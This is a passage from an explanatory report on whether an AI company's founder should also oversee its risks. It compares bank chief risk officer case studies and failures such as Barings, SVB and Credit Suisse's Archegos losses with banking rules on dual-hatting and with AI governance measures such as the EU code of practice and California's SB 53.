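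The Canadian power company Electroworks tried to make this division within one person. *The Triumph of the Humble Chief Risk Officer* (Mikes, 2014) describes how its head of internal audit also took on risk management, although he thought it might be "a little bit of a conflict". He kept the records of his risk workshops confidential and separate from the audit files, let nobody else work on both, and came to meetings in a baseball cap labelled with his role at the time. As an auditor, he still knew what he had heard as a risk manager. Managers took part anyway, and a member of his team recalled running 60 workshops in one year. But he had no business results to protect, so his conflict was milder than a founder's would be.

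A founder may be the first to hear of a problem and still be slow to take it seriously. Kaplan and Mikes (2016), in *Risk Management*, draw on seven case studies to argue that strong biases keep managers from thinking hard about their own risks. They see the risk function as a way to force managers to discuss those risks.

### When companies listen to risk officers

Researchers have spent time inside companies to see whether colleagues ignore separate risk officers. *How experts gain influence* (Mikes, Hall and Millo, 2013) compared two British banks, Saxon and Anglo, whose risk groups had the same influence in theory. In practice, Saxon's group took part in critical work throughout the bank, while Anglo's had little visibility outside its own specialty. Saxon's risk managers looked for important issues they could help with. They built tools such as quarterly risk reports, included business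 managers' ideas in them, and made sure everyone could understand the findings. Anglo's risk managers did only some of this well.

*How do risk managers become influential?* (2014), a five-year study of two UK-based banks, also attributes influence to tools and to personal connections with decision makers, both of which take time to build. CBS News' *How Box-Tickers Can Become C-Level Strategists* describes a risk manager at a British bank whose role grew over about a decade. At one key moment, she sent out 10,000 booklets that presented her department's view of risk as a view for the whole bank. A founder has that standing from the start, and an AI company that releases a new model every few months can't wait ten years for its risk officer to gain it.

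Seniority doesn't guarantee influence. *From Counting Risk to Making Risk Count* (Mikes, 2011) draws on in-depth studies of two banks and 53 interviews at five others. At one bank, the chief risk officer reported directly to the chief executive but spoke only about measured risks and capital, leaving strategy to others. The bank lost heavily in the credit crisis. Its director of risk methodologies said afterwards that it had not been his job to urge the board to act before the danger was certain.

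At another bank, Goethebank, the chief risk officer reported to the chief financial officer and had only about 30 staff at headquarters, yet he took part in discussions of strategy and set the agenda of the board's risk committee. The bank was recovering from strategic mistakes and losses, which made top managers more willing to listen to him. But when his team noticed a worsening trend in the share portfolio of the bank's insurance division in 2002, the bank acted only after the losses had appeared in its accounts. We would expect this kind of failure if the argument for giving oversight to founders is right.

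A third bank's chief risk officer gained influence by getting risk figures quickly. Every morning at nine he received a list of the nine positions that could each cost the bank half a billion in a quarter. The figures skipped the usual price checks, and he accepted that they might be wrong. Because he had them, he was included in the board's discussions during the crisis, and by 2010 many people expected him to become chief executive. That prospect might also have given him a reason to stay on good terms with the business.

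Mikes also found that when Electroworks' risk chief retired in 2012 and his successor reported to the treasurer instead of the chief executive, the team's reach stayed the same. The successor thought orders from the top would have been a weakness. He preferred the chief executive to ask managers how their plans could go wrong and then send them to him for help.

At the toymaker Magic Toys, the chief risk officer warned the board that the company might miss its target of 11% sales growth, when consumer sales had grown 8% so far that year. The warning reached the board partly because the chief financial officer, who had a stake in the target, let him send it despite disagreeing.

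In these studies, colleagues sometimes ignored separate officers and sometimes listened to them. At Electroworks and Magic Toys, the two successes Mikes describes, influence mostly meant getting managers to discuss risks and adjust their plans, which is easier than stopping a product the company depends on. None of the officers was a founder, so the claim that founders prevail more often is based on theory and on their evident power within their companies.

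### Staff and computing power

If a safety test needs ten engineers and a week on the company's computers, a founder who heads research can order it that afternoon. A separate officer usually has to request those resources, often from the person who would have to give them up. Richard Herring, a finance professor at the Wharton School, says executives tend to invest in risk management mostly when risks threaten losses, and he considers securing a steady flow of resources a primary duty of a chief risk officer (Hintze, 2025, *The ever-expanding role of chief risk officer*).

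But the founder who can assign computing power to a safety test can also withhold it. If she heads research, each week of testing takes time from training her next model. A separate officer with a fixed budget might get less computing power than a generous founder would give, but could count on it even when the founder was behind schedule.

Electroworks gave its risk team, which had two or three people and no large budget, some influence over spending. Engineers had to rank proposed investments by how much risk they estimated each would remove per dollar, using forms the risk team helped design. A project that cut a risk score by 6 points for $2 million would rank above one that cut it by 8 points for $4 million. This worked because top managers accepted the ranking. An AI company could adopt a similar rule for computing time if its founders agreed to follow it.

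### Giving a separate officer the same authority

A board can give a separate officer much of a founder's authority. It can make the chief risk officer as senior as the head of research, give him a veto over launches and let him meet directors alone, as the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision recommends for banks. Chief risk officers told the consultancy McKinsey that they spend up to 56% of their time with the executive team and the board, according to Hintze. Banks have also promoted people to the post from complex trading businesses or finance, who bring inside knowledge with them.

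In the numerical example, a veto might raise the officer's success rate from 40% to 90%, so that he would stop 72 dangers to the founder's 54. But if staff told him so little that he spotted only 50, he would stop 45. Once the two have equal authority, whoever spots more dangers stops more, so the case for the founder depends entirely on what she knows and how early she hears of problems.

A late veto is expensive to use. Aghion and Tirole consider a superior who can stop a project only after it has started. Because stopping it is costly, the superior steps in only when the potential loss is large. If cancelling a finished product would waste $50 million, an officer who counts that cost will let through a flaw that he expects to do $30 million of damage. A founder who notices the flaw at the design stage might fix it for $1 million. An officer could do the same if the company invited him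 to the design meetings.

A founder who oversees risk brings years of work on the technology and standing with the staff, which a board can't give to a separate risk officer. These advantages matter most when a young company has trouble hiring a qualified outsider, or when a decision is too urgent to wait for an officer to learn the subject. A founder who controls enough votes can also refuse investors who want a launch, while an officer can't if those investors can replace the board that protects him.

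The founder can use all of these advantages without holding the oversight post. She can tell the officer what she knows, order the tests he asks for and back his objections in front of the staff, much as Electroworks' chief executive sent managers to the risk team. The officer still needs the will to object. *The Hazards of Expert Control* (Dobbin, 2017) reports that banks' holdings of untested new derivatives rose sharply after many of them appointed chief risk officers. He also needs protection when he objects to a project the founder loves, because she can withdraw his authority unless it comes from the board or the law.

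## What do banking and AI rules say about combining the roles?

Bank regulators generally expect a large bank to keep its chief risk officer out of its business lines and to get the board's approval before removing the officer. AI developers face looser rules. The nearest equivalent is a European code of practice under which the executive who monitors a model's risks should not also run research or product development. American state laws on frontier AI require companies to publish their safety policies but let them choose who enforces those policies.

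### The Basel Committee's ban and its exception

The Basel Committee's *Corporate governance principles for banks* (2015) replaced the 2010 version and strengthened its guidance on risk management. Under Principle 6, a bank should have an independent risk function, led by a chief risk officer (CRO) with enough stature, resources and access to the board to do the job.

In the 2026 edition of its principles, the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision writes that there should be no "dual hatting". It says that, in principle, the chief operating officer, CFO, chief auditor or any "other senior manager" should not also serve as chief risk officer.

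The Committee doesn't explain its choice of posts, but combining each with the risk role would cause a different problem. A CFO has an earnings target and may also run a portfolio, like the finance chief with the bonds. A chief operating officer runs the systems and staff whose failures the risk function has to count, and often has to cut costs. A chief auditor has no profits to protect, but he is supposed to check the risk function's work, so he would be checking his own. Electroworks accepted this conflict when its head of internal audit took on risk management.

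The words "other senior manager" extend the ban to a head of lending or a founder who runs a division. The Committee accepts that some banks use a different title for the CRO, but it treats the post as equivalent only if the holder meets the same standard of independence. The holder should not manage or have financial responsibility for a business line or revenue-generating function.

The words "in principle" allow exceptions, which the Committee describes in a footnote. Where a bank can't avoid a combined role, for instance because it is small and short of staff, the two jobs should be compatible and should not weaken the bank's checks and balances. The Committee's example is a CRO who also takes the lead on one type of risk, which is a modest exception because both jobs belong to the second line. The finance chief at the $20 billion bank would have trouble qualifying for this exception,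 because her bank can presumably afford a CRO and her holding both posts removes the check on her own bond purchases.

The Committee also wants the board or its risk committee to approve the CRO's appointment, dismissal, pay and budget, and the bank to discuss the reasons for any removal with its supervisor. This stops a chief executive who is tired of the CRO's objections from quietly replacing them or cutting their staff. These protections work less well for someone with two posts. For example, a board that loses confidence in a CRO who is also CFO may keep her as CRO because it doesn't want to lose its CFO.

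The ban drew criticism while it was still a draft. Chambers (2015), then president of the Institute of Internal Auditors, wrote to the Committee that dual-hatting is a weakness in all three lines, not only when it involves the CRO. His position is stricter than the IIA's general model, which lets one person hold first and second line roles. He also asked for a "comply-or-explain" option, under which a bank with a combined role would have to give its reasons.

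The 2026 edition contains neither change. The Committee covers some other conflicts under separate headings, such as one person both approving and making a payment, but uses the term dual-hatting only for the CRO. A comply-or-explain rule would have made it easier to see how often banks use the exception. It might also have made the exception easier to use, because a bank of any size could have written an explanation.

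### What a Basel guideline can and cannot do

The Basel Committee's *Consolidated guidelines and sound practices* (2026), a consultation paper, acknowledges that the Committee's decisions "have no legal force". Countries put them into effect through their own laws and supervisory rules, in ways that differ a good deal.

The Basel Committee's ban on dual-hatting is a guideline, which carries less weight than a standard. Committee members have agreed to implement the standards in full for internationally active banks, and the Committee monitors whether they do. Guidelines only elaborate on the standards. According to the Committee's *Basel Consolidated Guidelines*, the programme that assesses whether countries have adopted the standards does not cover guidelines, and neither does the programme that assesses the quality of their bank supervision. A country could therefore ignore the ban without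 getting a worse mark in either assessment.

In the February 2026 consultation, the Committee proposed to gather 76 existing guidelines and statements of sound practice into one collection and cut their length by about three-quarters. It said the consolidation did not change any policy, and warned that some chapters might no longer match the views of all its members. It also asked which topics deserved a more substantive review. The Committee has since finalised the collection, according to a notice from the Bank of Japan (2026).

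A non-binding guideline can still matter, because a supervisor who objects to a bank's combined role can cite it, and a country that wants a binding ban can copy its text.

### Bahrain turns "should" into "must"

Bahrain copied it almost word for word in rule *HC-6.6.4* (2018) of its banking rulebook, which names the same three posts but says "must not" instead of "should in principle not". The rule applies to all conventional (non-Islamic) banks and does not itself exempt small ones. The CRO reports directly to the board or one of its committees, and to the chief executive only for administrative purposes.

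A later rule in Bahrain, *HC-8.1.7* (April 2023), goes further than the Basel text in two respects. It bars the CRO from having approval authority over any business line, whereas the Basel Committee only cautions against such authority and mentions a veto as an alternative. A CRO who voted in favour of loans would seem to break the Bahraini rule, while one who could only block them arguably would not. The rule also requires the CRO to meet regularly with the board, its risk committee or its non-executive directors without the chief executive present. The Basel Committee asks only that the CRO be able to hold such meetings, but a CRO may worry that requesting one would signal a quarrel, which is not a concern if the meetings are routine.

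A firm ban is easy to enforce because a supervisor only has to look at the organisation chart, without deciding whether two jobs are compatible. The burden falls on small banks, which must find a qualified person with no other senior post.

### The European Union's conflict-of-interest test

Article 76(5) of the EU's 2013 Capital Requirements Directive, which member states had to write into national law, requires the head of risk to be an independent senior manager with distinct responsibility for the risk function. If the bank's activities are too small or simple to justify a special appointment, another senior person may do the job, provided there is no conflict of interest. Nobody may remove the head of risk without the prior approval of the board in its supervisory role.

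The test depends on what a person does, and titles matter less than in Bahrain. A small bank's general counsel could probably pass. The finance chief with the bond portfolio would fail because she would be ruling on her own purchases. A CFO who only kept the accounts is a harder case, since her bonus may still depend on profit. The bank decides first, and its supervisor may disagree.

In its 2021 guidelines, the European Banking Authority (EBA), the EU agency that writes common guidance for bank supervisors, allowed a bank to combine risk management with compliance if its size and complexity justified that, but not to combine internal audit with either. Allowing risk and compliance to be combined fits the earlier point that someone who heads both has no sales target to protect.

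The EBA has now revised those guidelines. A&O Shearman's *European Banking Authority Publishes Final Revised Guidelines On Internal Governance* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that the new version isn't legally binding, though banks must make every effort to comply. The main changes it lists concern the record of who does what, which a 2024 amendment to the directive made compulsory. The list doesn't include the merging of control functions. Each board member, senior manager and holder of a key function now needs a written statement of their duties, according to an EBA press release in Mondo Visione's *The EBA Consults On Revised Guidelines On Internal Governance* (2025). The bank must also map how all these duties fit together.

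These documents could expose a combined role. A&O Shearman notes that a person with several roles at one bank needs only one statement, so the finance chief's statement would show a supervisor both the earnings target and the risk limits. If she held her two posts at different companies in the same group, she would have two statements, and the supervisor would have to compare them. The map has to show reporting lines and how the bank makes decisions, and the bank should be able to use it to find gaps between people's roles and its activities. But a map with no gaps can still show the same person in two roles that ought to check each other.

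The EBA treats a chief executive's move to chair of the same bank's board as a conflict in itself, because she would then supervise decisions she made as chief executive. Its draft guidelines set a cooling-off period for such moves, but the EBA shortened the period and narrowed its scope after complaints that the draft was too prescriptive. A treasurer who becomes CRO has the same problem, and the EBA's remedy is also a waiting period.

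### Two American approaches

The Federal Reserve adopted its CRO requirement in 2014 under the Dodd-Frank Act, the main US banking law passed after the financial crisis. Bank holding companies (companies that own banks) with at least $50 billion of assets must appoint a CRO. The CRO must have experience managing risk at a large, complex firm and report directly to both the chief executive and the board's risk committee. The rule does not list any positions that the CRO is barred from also holding.

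The rule does require the company to make sure that the CRO's pay and other incentives are consistent with an objective assessment of the company's risks. A company would struggle to meet that condition if its CRO were also a CFO with a large bonus for profit. It could reduce the bonus, but Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts that the CFO would then put in less effort. The rule therefore discourages combining the roles but does not ban it.

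The OCC's guidelines for large national banks come closer to a ban. They bar any executive of a front line unit from overseeing an independent risk management unit. The finance chief with the bonds fits the OCC's definition of such an executive. The board or its risk committee must also approve the appointment, removal and pay of the executive who heads risk. If a bank doesn't meet the guidelines, the OCC can require a plan to fix the problem, and can issue an enforceable order if the bank doesn't submit the plan or follow it.

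These guidelines have applied to banks with at least $50 billion of assets. In December 2025 the OCC proposed raising the threshold to $700 billion, which would leave only a handful of the largest banks covered. A $600 billion bank would then no longer have to follow the OCC's guideline on front line executives, although its holding company would still need a CRO under the Federal Reserve's 2014 rule.

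The table applies each rule to the hypothetical bank with $20 billion of assets.

| Rule | Could the finance chief also be CRO? | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Basel Committee on Banking Supervision | Not in principle, unless the bank can't avoid it | None of its own |
| Bahrain, *HC-6.6.4* | No | Binding |
| EU directive of 2013 | Only if the bank is too small or simple for a separate head of risk and she has no conflict of interest | Binding through national law |
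| Federal Reserve rule of 2014 | The rule doesn't prevent it, because the bank is below $50 billion | Binding |
| OCC guidelines | The guidelines don't prevent it, because the bank is below $50 billion | Enforceable by order |

American supervisors could still object to the arrangement when examining the bank, since they can criticise poor risk management at a bank of any size. But they would have to argue from the facts of the case, while a supervisor in Bahrain could cite the rule.

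### Why small banks get more room

Proportionality is the principle that smaller or simpler firms may meet a rule in a lighter way. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision says banks should apply its governance principles according to their size, complexity, structure, economic significance, risk profile and business model. It expects large and internationally active banks to have a CRO. Whether other banks should have one depends on their risks and local requirements.

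The usual justification for letting small banks combine the roles is cost. Suppose a risk officer and two analysts cost $600,000 a year. That is 15% of the profit of a bank that earns $4 million, but only 0.15% of the profit of a bank that earns $400 million. A small bank also tends to have simpler risks, and its failure harms fewer outsiders, though they may bear just as large a share of the harm.

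However, there is a good argument that combining the roles weakens oversight more at a small bank, because fewer senior people are there to challenge decisions. If a large bank's CFO also ran risk, the treasurer, several division heads and a well-staffed audit team might still notice a problem. At a small bank, there may be nobody else who understands the bond portfolio.

The Committee partly answers this by keeping some requirements for all banks. It says that even in smaller banks, more than one person should take key management decisions. It also wants banks to avoid giving anyone conflicting duties, and to monitor independently any conflicts that remain. A small bank whose CFO is also its CRO could meet the first requirement by having the chief executive and a director sign off on large bond purchases. This would restore a second check on those purchases, though perhaps not by experts.

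Proportionality is harder to apply to AI. A bank's size is a fair guide to how much damage it can do, because the damage would come through its loans and deposits. But a frontier AI company with a few hundred employees could train a model as harmful as one from a company a hundred times larger. If regulators copied the banks' size thresholds, they might exempt the firms whose risks concern them. The Committee's longer list of factors, which includes a firm's risk profile, is a better starting point than assets or headcount.

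### The EU's code for AI developers

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning risks of large-scale harm to the public. The Act doesn't specify which executive should do this. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025, fills in much of the detail. Developers can choose to sign it and use it to show that they comply with the Act.

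Measure 8.1 of the code's Safety and Security chapter divides responsibility for systemic risk into four parts, which closely resemble the three lines with a board on top:

- **Oversight** belongs to a committee of the board or another suitable independent body.
- **Ownership** belongs to executives who run the activities that create the risk, such as the head of research or the head of product.
- **Support and monitoring** belong to at least one other executive, such as a chief risk officer.
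- **Assurance** belongs to someone like a head of internal audit, with outside help where appropriate.

The code's most important line for a combined role is that the executive responsible for support and monitoring must not also be responsible for core business activities that may create systemic risk, such as research and product development. A co-founder who directs research can and should own the risk, but she can't also be the executive who monitors whether the company is handling it properly. This is much the same position as that of Campos and colleagues, who wanted senior managers to own risks and a separate executive to challenge them.

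The ban is not absolute, because it is one of the conditions under which the Commission presumes that a company has fulfilled the measure. The underlying commitment is to define responsibilities clearly and allocate them in a way that suits the company's structure. A company that combined the roles would lose the presumption and would have to persuade the Commission that its own arrangement is adequate, perhaps by pointing to a strong board committee or outside evaluators. The rules are also looser for smaller companies, which can, for example, give oversight to one board member instead of a committee.

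The condition applies only to an executive's responsibilities, so a founder with a large shareholding could monitor risk without breaking it if she had no research or product duties. An executive who monitors risk but reports to the head of research would also meet the letter of the condition, though she would have little standing to object to her own boss. One practical weakness of separate officers is that they must ask the business for resources. The code addresses this in Measure 8.2, under which signatories commit to giving the people responsible for systemic risk suitable staff, money, information and computing power.

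The Commission's list of signatories, published in August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta declined to sign. Companies that don't sign must still comply with the Act and show in some other way that they do. The code's wording matters to Anthropic because it has given the post of Responsible Scaling Officer to a co-founder.

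The Commission's power to enforce these parts of the Act began in August 2026. It can ask developers for documents, evaluate their models and fine them for breaking the Act, up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Having the wrong person in a post is not itself a breach, so a combined role would most likely come up as part of a wider case, in which the Commission argued that a developer had assessed its risks badly, partly because of how it divided the work.

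### What American state laws leave to the company

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish and follow a frontier safety framework. The framework must describe, among other things, the company's internal governance practices for ensuring that staff carry it out.

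The law doesn't prescribe those practices. A company could write that its head of research decides whether a model is safe to release, and it would comply as long as she did. If it promised that an independent officer would decide but let the head of research do it, it would break its own framework and therefore the law. The company could avoid this by changing the framework first, provided it published the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law therefore makes combined roles more visible and punishes companies for hiding them, but gives companies no reason to avoid them.

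This gives companies a reason not to promise strict separation, since the promise creates a legal risk that a vaguer competitor avoids. The effect may be small, because the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. A company that stood to earn $100 million from a launch, as in the earlier example, would worry more about its reputation than about the penalty.

SB 53 protects people who work under a combined role. Large developers must give employees an anonymous way to report serious dangers, and must pass the reports to officers and directors at least every quarter. If an employee accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, the company doesn't have to share the report with that person. An engineer who thinks the co-founder in charge of safety is hiding a bad test result can therefore reach the rest of the board without going through her. But the engineer has to know about the result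 and be willing to report her, which is hard when his career depends on her.

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have required developers to designate senior staff to ensure compliance, but it would not have barred those staff from running research. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it close to California's law. The amended act takes effect in January 2027.

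Naming a responsible person is useful even without a rule on independence, because regulators then know whom to question. But it can also encourage companies to combine the roles. A company that needs to put a senior person's name on a form may choose its best-known technical founder, who already has the authority to make people comply.

### The White House accord

The federal government has so far relied on promises. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump that is voluntary and cannot be enforced in court. The companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported that month in "Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development".

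All three commitments are compatible with a combined role. A company could have an external auditor, who does the work of the third line, and a board committee, which oversees all the lines, while its head of research also ran the second line. The committee would help only if it heard from someone other than her. An auditor might notice that nobody independent had challenged a launch decision, but auditors usually review decisions after they are made, which may be too late if the company has already released the model.

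## What happened at banks that combined the roles?

Many small banks use the lighter treatment that regulators allow them. *When Do You Need a Chief Risk Officer?* (Stewart, 2026) reports that 54% of banks in a 2026 survey by Bank Director, a trade magazine, have a chief risk officer. The share is 61% among banks with $1 billion to $5 billion of assets and 96% among those with $5 billion to $10 billion. A 2012 Risk Management Association study, cited by American Banker, found that 60% of banks with $3 billion to $10 billion of assets had one, and 12% of banks below $250 million did.

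Neither survey shows how many CROs hold a second job, or who oversees risk at banks without a CRO. Stewart writes only that banks too small to afford a CRO give the duties to other staff. Having a separate CRO also doesn't guarantee independence, since 81% of the banks in the 2026 survey said their CRO reported directly to the chief executive.

### Small banks that share out the job

The banks that spoke to American Banker gave practical reasons for combining posts. First United Bank and Trust, an Oklahoma bank with $3 billion of assets, made Stephen Phillips both chief credit officer and chief risk officer. He said lending was the bank's largest risk and his background suited both jobs, but he expected the bank to split them eventually. Phillips had been the chief commercial loan officer, so at first he was probably overseeing some loans that his own team had made.

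At Empire National Bank in New York State, which had $511 million of assets, Diane Murray remained chief compliance officer when she became CRO. She explained that people at a small bank "wear different hats". The bank later appointed a new compliance chief and kept her as the deputy. Her combination was milder than Phillips's because both of her jobs were in the second line.

Mark Beasley, who advises state-chartered banks on risk management at North Carolina State University, knew of one institution where the chief operating officer led the risk programme and another where the head of internal audit did. The Basel Committee names both posts in its ban on combining roles. Beasley still advises a reluctant bank to start by giving the risk title to an existing employee, because he knows it will refuse to add a full-time salary and he thinks having someone responsible for risk part-time is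 better than having no one.

Good candidates are also scarce. The chief operating officer of Choice Financial Group, a North Dakota bank with $6 billion of assets, told Stewart that CRO is its hardest post to fill. An officer at a $736 million bank in western Kentucky, where a team of managers shares the CRO's work, doubted that he could find anyone locally who understood both technology and lending.

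None of these banks had given the job to its finance chief, which would be the hardest combination to defend. These accounts don't show whether the arrangements did any harm. The detailed evidence comes from official inquiries into much larger failures, where the arrangements were different.

### Barings and the trader who kept his own records

Barings, an old British merchant bank, collapsed in February 1995 after Nick Leeson, a trader in its Singapore office, ran up huge losses on contracts tied to Japanese shares and government bonds. Leeson also ran the back office, which processed his trades. A back office normally protects a bank by checking traders' reports of what they bought and sold against other records, but the people who would have caught Leeson this way worked for him.

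The Chancellor of the Exchequer presented the official findings to Parliament that July and said that Leeson's control of the back office had made his deception easier (Hansard, 1995). According to Hansard's House of Lords record, the bank's internal auditors had seen the danger in 1994 and recommended that a trader should not have that responsibility. The bank failed anyway, which shows how little internal auditors can do when managers don't act on their findings.

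Holding two jobs let Leeson hide his losses, but it doesn't explain why nobody in London looked harder. His trading was supposed to be arbitrage, which means buying something in one market and immediately selling it in another at a slightly higher price. This carries almost no risk and should earn only modest profits, because other traders quickly close the gap. Leeson reported extraordinary profits in 1994, and the bank's managers did not question them. They also had some information about the account in which he hid his losses, but never analysed it. Throughout that year, nobody at Barings accepted responsibility for his activities.

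The Board of Banking Supervision's *Report into the collapse of Barings Bank* (1995) gives several causes. When Lord Eatwell opened a debate on the report, he listed unauthorised and concealed trading first and a total failure of management second, according to Hansard. Running both trading and settlement helped Nick Leeson conceal the trading, but either a separate head of settlement or a manager who asked where the profits came from might have exposed him.

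Most of the net loss came in the last two weeks of February, when every market in which Leeson held a position moved against him, according to the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995). If someone had found the account even as late as January, the loss would have been much smaller.

Leeson's case is only partly comparable to that of executives who oversee their own risks. He was hiding facts he knew, while a finance chief who picks a convenient assumption about depositors may believe it. In both cases, the person taking the risk also controlled the record of it, so everyone above relied on that person's figures. Barings had nobody in Singapore to challenge Leeson's figures.

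### Silicon Valley Bank's empty post

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), a $212 billion lender to technology start-ups, failed in March 2023 after going without a chief risk officer for much of the previous year. Laura Izurieta stopped doing the job in April 2022 and formally left in October, and Kim Olson took over in December, according to Bloomberg Law's *SVB's Lack of Risk Officer Emerges as Focus for Fed, Lawyers* (2023). American rules require a bank of that size to have a chief risk officer.

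A vacancy can turn into a combined role, because without a risk officer, the managers who hold a position may end up deciding whether it breaks a limit. SVB did not answer when Fortune (2023) asked how it had managed its risks between the two appointments. If its finance staff made these decisions, the bank in effect had a combined role for about eight months, whereas if Izurieta's deputies made them, it had a weakened second line.

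SVB failed in much the way the hypothetical finance chief's bank might have. Interest rates rose, its bonds lost value, and depositors withdrew their money. In the letter introducing its review, the Federal Reserve (2023) called the failure "a textbook case of mismanagement". It blamed senior leaders for failing to manage basic interest rate and liquidity risk, directors for failing to hold them to account, and its own supervisors for not acting forcefully enough. It also noted that SVB depended unusually heavily on one kind of customer and on deposits above the insured limit, whose owners have the most reason to leave quickly.

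The Federal Reserve inspector general's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) similarly found that supervisors had not changed their approach as the bank's risks changed. All these weaknesses involve people who were in their posts throughout 2022.

The vacancy's effect depends on what a CRO could still have done. A good CRO could not have undone the bond purchases SVB had made by April 2022, but she could have pressed the bank to hedge, sell some bonds at a loss, or raise capital while investors were still calm. Each step would have cost money at a time when the bank's leaders did not see the need. A weak CRO would probably have made little difference, and James Lam, a consultant and former risk chief, told Banking Dive that SVB lacked a strong, independent one.

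SVB's directors had reason to notice that the CRO position was vacant. The CRO reported directly to the board's risk committee, which was responsible for hiring and dismissing that officer, according to Fortune. Reed Kathrein, a lawyer who brings cases for shareholders, told Insurance Journal (2023) that the absence was more notable because the committee was meeting so often. He was looking for grounds to sue, but it's a fair point, since the CRO's job was to brief the directors on risk.

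Clifford Rossi, a former risk chief of Citigroup's consumer lending group, said in ThinkAdvisor's *SVB Had No Chief Risk Officer for Months* (2023) that his post had been open for eight months before he joined in 2007. He thought such a gap could make it hard to manage risk properly. His example isn't very reassuring, since Citigroup needed a government rescue in 2008. But it suggests that long vacancies are common enough that many banks must have survived them, so SVB's vacancy alone can't explain its failure.

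### Credit Suisse's many hats

In July 2020 Credit Suisse merged its risk and compliance departments under Lara Warner, who was already its chief risk officer. It announced the change alongside a plan to save about $430 million a year, according to Radical Compliance's *Credit Suisse Reorgs Risk, Compliance* (2020). The bank explained on its website that one department could set priorities across financial and other risks together. Eight months later it lost about $5.5 billion when one client, Archegos Capital Management, defaulted.

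The merger was probably a minor factor, despite its suspicious timing. Like Murray at Empire National, Warner had no earnings target to protect. She had been finance chief and then also operating chief of the investment bank, where the loss occurred, according to the Harvard Kennedy School, but she had given up both jobs years earlier. Warner, the group CRO, may have had too much to do after the merger. But she did not recall hearing of Archegos until the evening of 24 March 2021, two days before the default, so the breakdown began with the people who should have told her.

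That detail comes from Credit Suisse's *Report on Archegos Capital Management* (2021), which a committee of four directors produced with a law firm after more than 80 interviews. The committee found no fraud inside the bank and no lack of risk controls on paper. The controls had flagged Archegos repeatedly, but neither the business nor the risk department did enough in response. Several people held two jobs, and the most harmful combination was well below Warner's level.

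Archegos invested the fortune of Bill Hwang, a former hedge fund manager. It often used swaps instead of buying shares. In a swap, the bank pays the client any gain on a set of shares, and the client pays the bank for any loss. The client puts down a deposit, called margin, in case it can't pay. Credit Suisse had asked Archegos for margin of about 20%, but in 2019 it agreed to 7.5% after Archegos said a competitor asked for less.

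Suppose a client takes a swap on $100 million of shares and deposits $7.5 million. The shares double, and the bank pays out the $100 million gain. The deposit is still $7.5 million, which is now less than 4% of a $200 million position. If the price then drops by 20%, the client owes $40 million. If it can't pay, the bank loses $32.5 million. A deposit kept at 20% of the shares' value would have covered the full $40 million. Credit Suisse called this dynamic margining, and most of Archegos's swaps didn't have it.

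A first-line risk unit, inside the business, was responsible for setting these deposits. Its head died in an accident in February 2020, and the business replaced him with an executive who had spent 13 years in sales and marketing, had never worked in risk, and had looked after Archegos as a salesman. The new head remained Archegos's main contact at the bank, so he had to both keep the client happy and demand more money from it.

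His next actions resemble the example of the finance chief and her deposits. In February 2021, engineers told him that applying the bank's existing rules for Archegos's other holdings to its swaps would require another $3 billion from Archegos. The committee found no evidence that he passed this figure to the risk department. He asked an analyst to draft gentler rules, which would have required about $1.3 billion, and sent the proposal to Archegos, which ignored it. Meanwhile, the risk department had suggested demanding $1 billion. The business side objected that this was "pretty much asking them to move their business", and the bank settled for $500 million.

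If Archegos had posted the $3 billion, the extra cash would have covered more than half of Credit Suisse's eventual loss. If Archegos had refused and left, the bank would have lost a client but avoided most of the danger. Either outcome would have been better for the bank, but a salesman would have been worse off if his client had left.

The committee put more weight on his inexperience than on his divided loyalty. It wrote that business managers can move into risk successfully, but that a marketing job was unlikely to have prepared him for this one. The bank had also been lenient with Archegos before he arrived, though his combined role made that leniency harder to end. The bank cut the deposit to 7.5% while his predecessor was still in charge, and since 2017 it had let Archegos exceed another limit for months at a time.

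Another dual role removed a check without creating a conflict of interest. The CRO of Credit Suisse's investment bank was also the CRO of the British subsidiaries that held the swaps. In the autumn of 2020, Archegos pushed one subsidiary over its limit for losses in a market crash, and the senior British risk officer approved a temporary increase without comment. The committee observed that two officers could have examined the risk independently, but Credit Suisse had only one "double-hatted" officer.

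*Only regulators can clear up Credit Suisse’s Archegos mess*, a Risk.net article, points out that the bank's finance chief, David Mathers, was also chief executive of those subsidiaries. American rules required each subsidiary's board or chief executive to review quarterly reports on its risks. Mathers also sat on the group committee that was supposed to hear about such problems, so he could have raised the warning there himself. It isn't known who at the bank was responsible for reading the reports. Holding both posts could have helped the bank by connecting its local and central managers, but only if he had time to read what he received.

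Others were overloaded too. The two co-heads of the business that served Archegos each ran another large sales or trading division. Neither thought he was responsible for American swap clients, although both received weekly reports that listed Archegos. Across the risk department, 37 of the 94 people who were managing directors in 2019 had left by March 2021. One analyst in the in-business risk unit had about 100 clients, up from about 15 or 20 in his old job.

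Credit Suisse's independent risk department did not restrain the business, which is the most uncomfortable evidence for supporters of separation. The department's credit risk analyst for Archegos complained in September 2020 that the business's own risk team was "run by a salesperson learning the role", and he kept raising concerns. More senior people in the department deferred to the business.

The staff overseeing Archegos's risk had capped the bank's potential loss to Archegos in a severe crash at $250 million, but by July 2020 they estimated that loss at $828 million. At the urging of the business, they switched to a milder scenario, in which shares in developed markets fell 20% instead of 30%. Even then the estimate was nearly double the limit. In February 2021 they doubled the limit to $500 million, just after lowering their rating of Archegos's creditworthiness. They argued more than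 once for exceptions on the grounds that Archegos was an important client.

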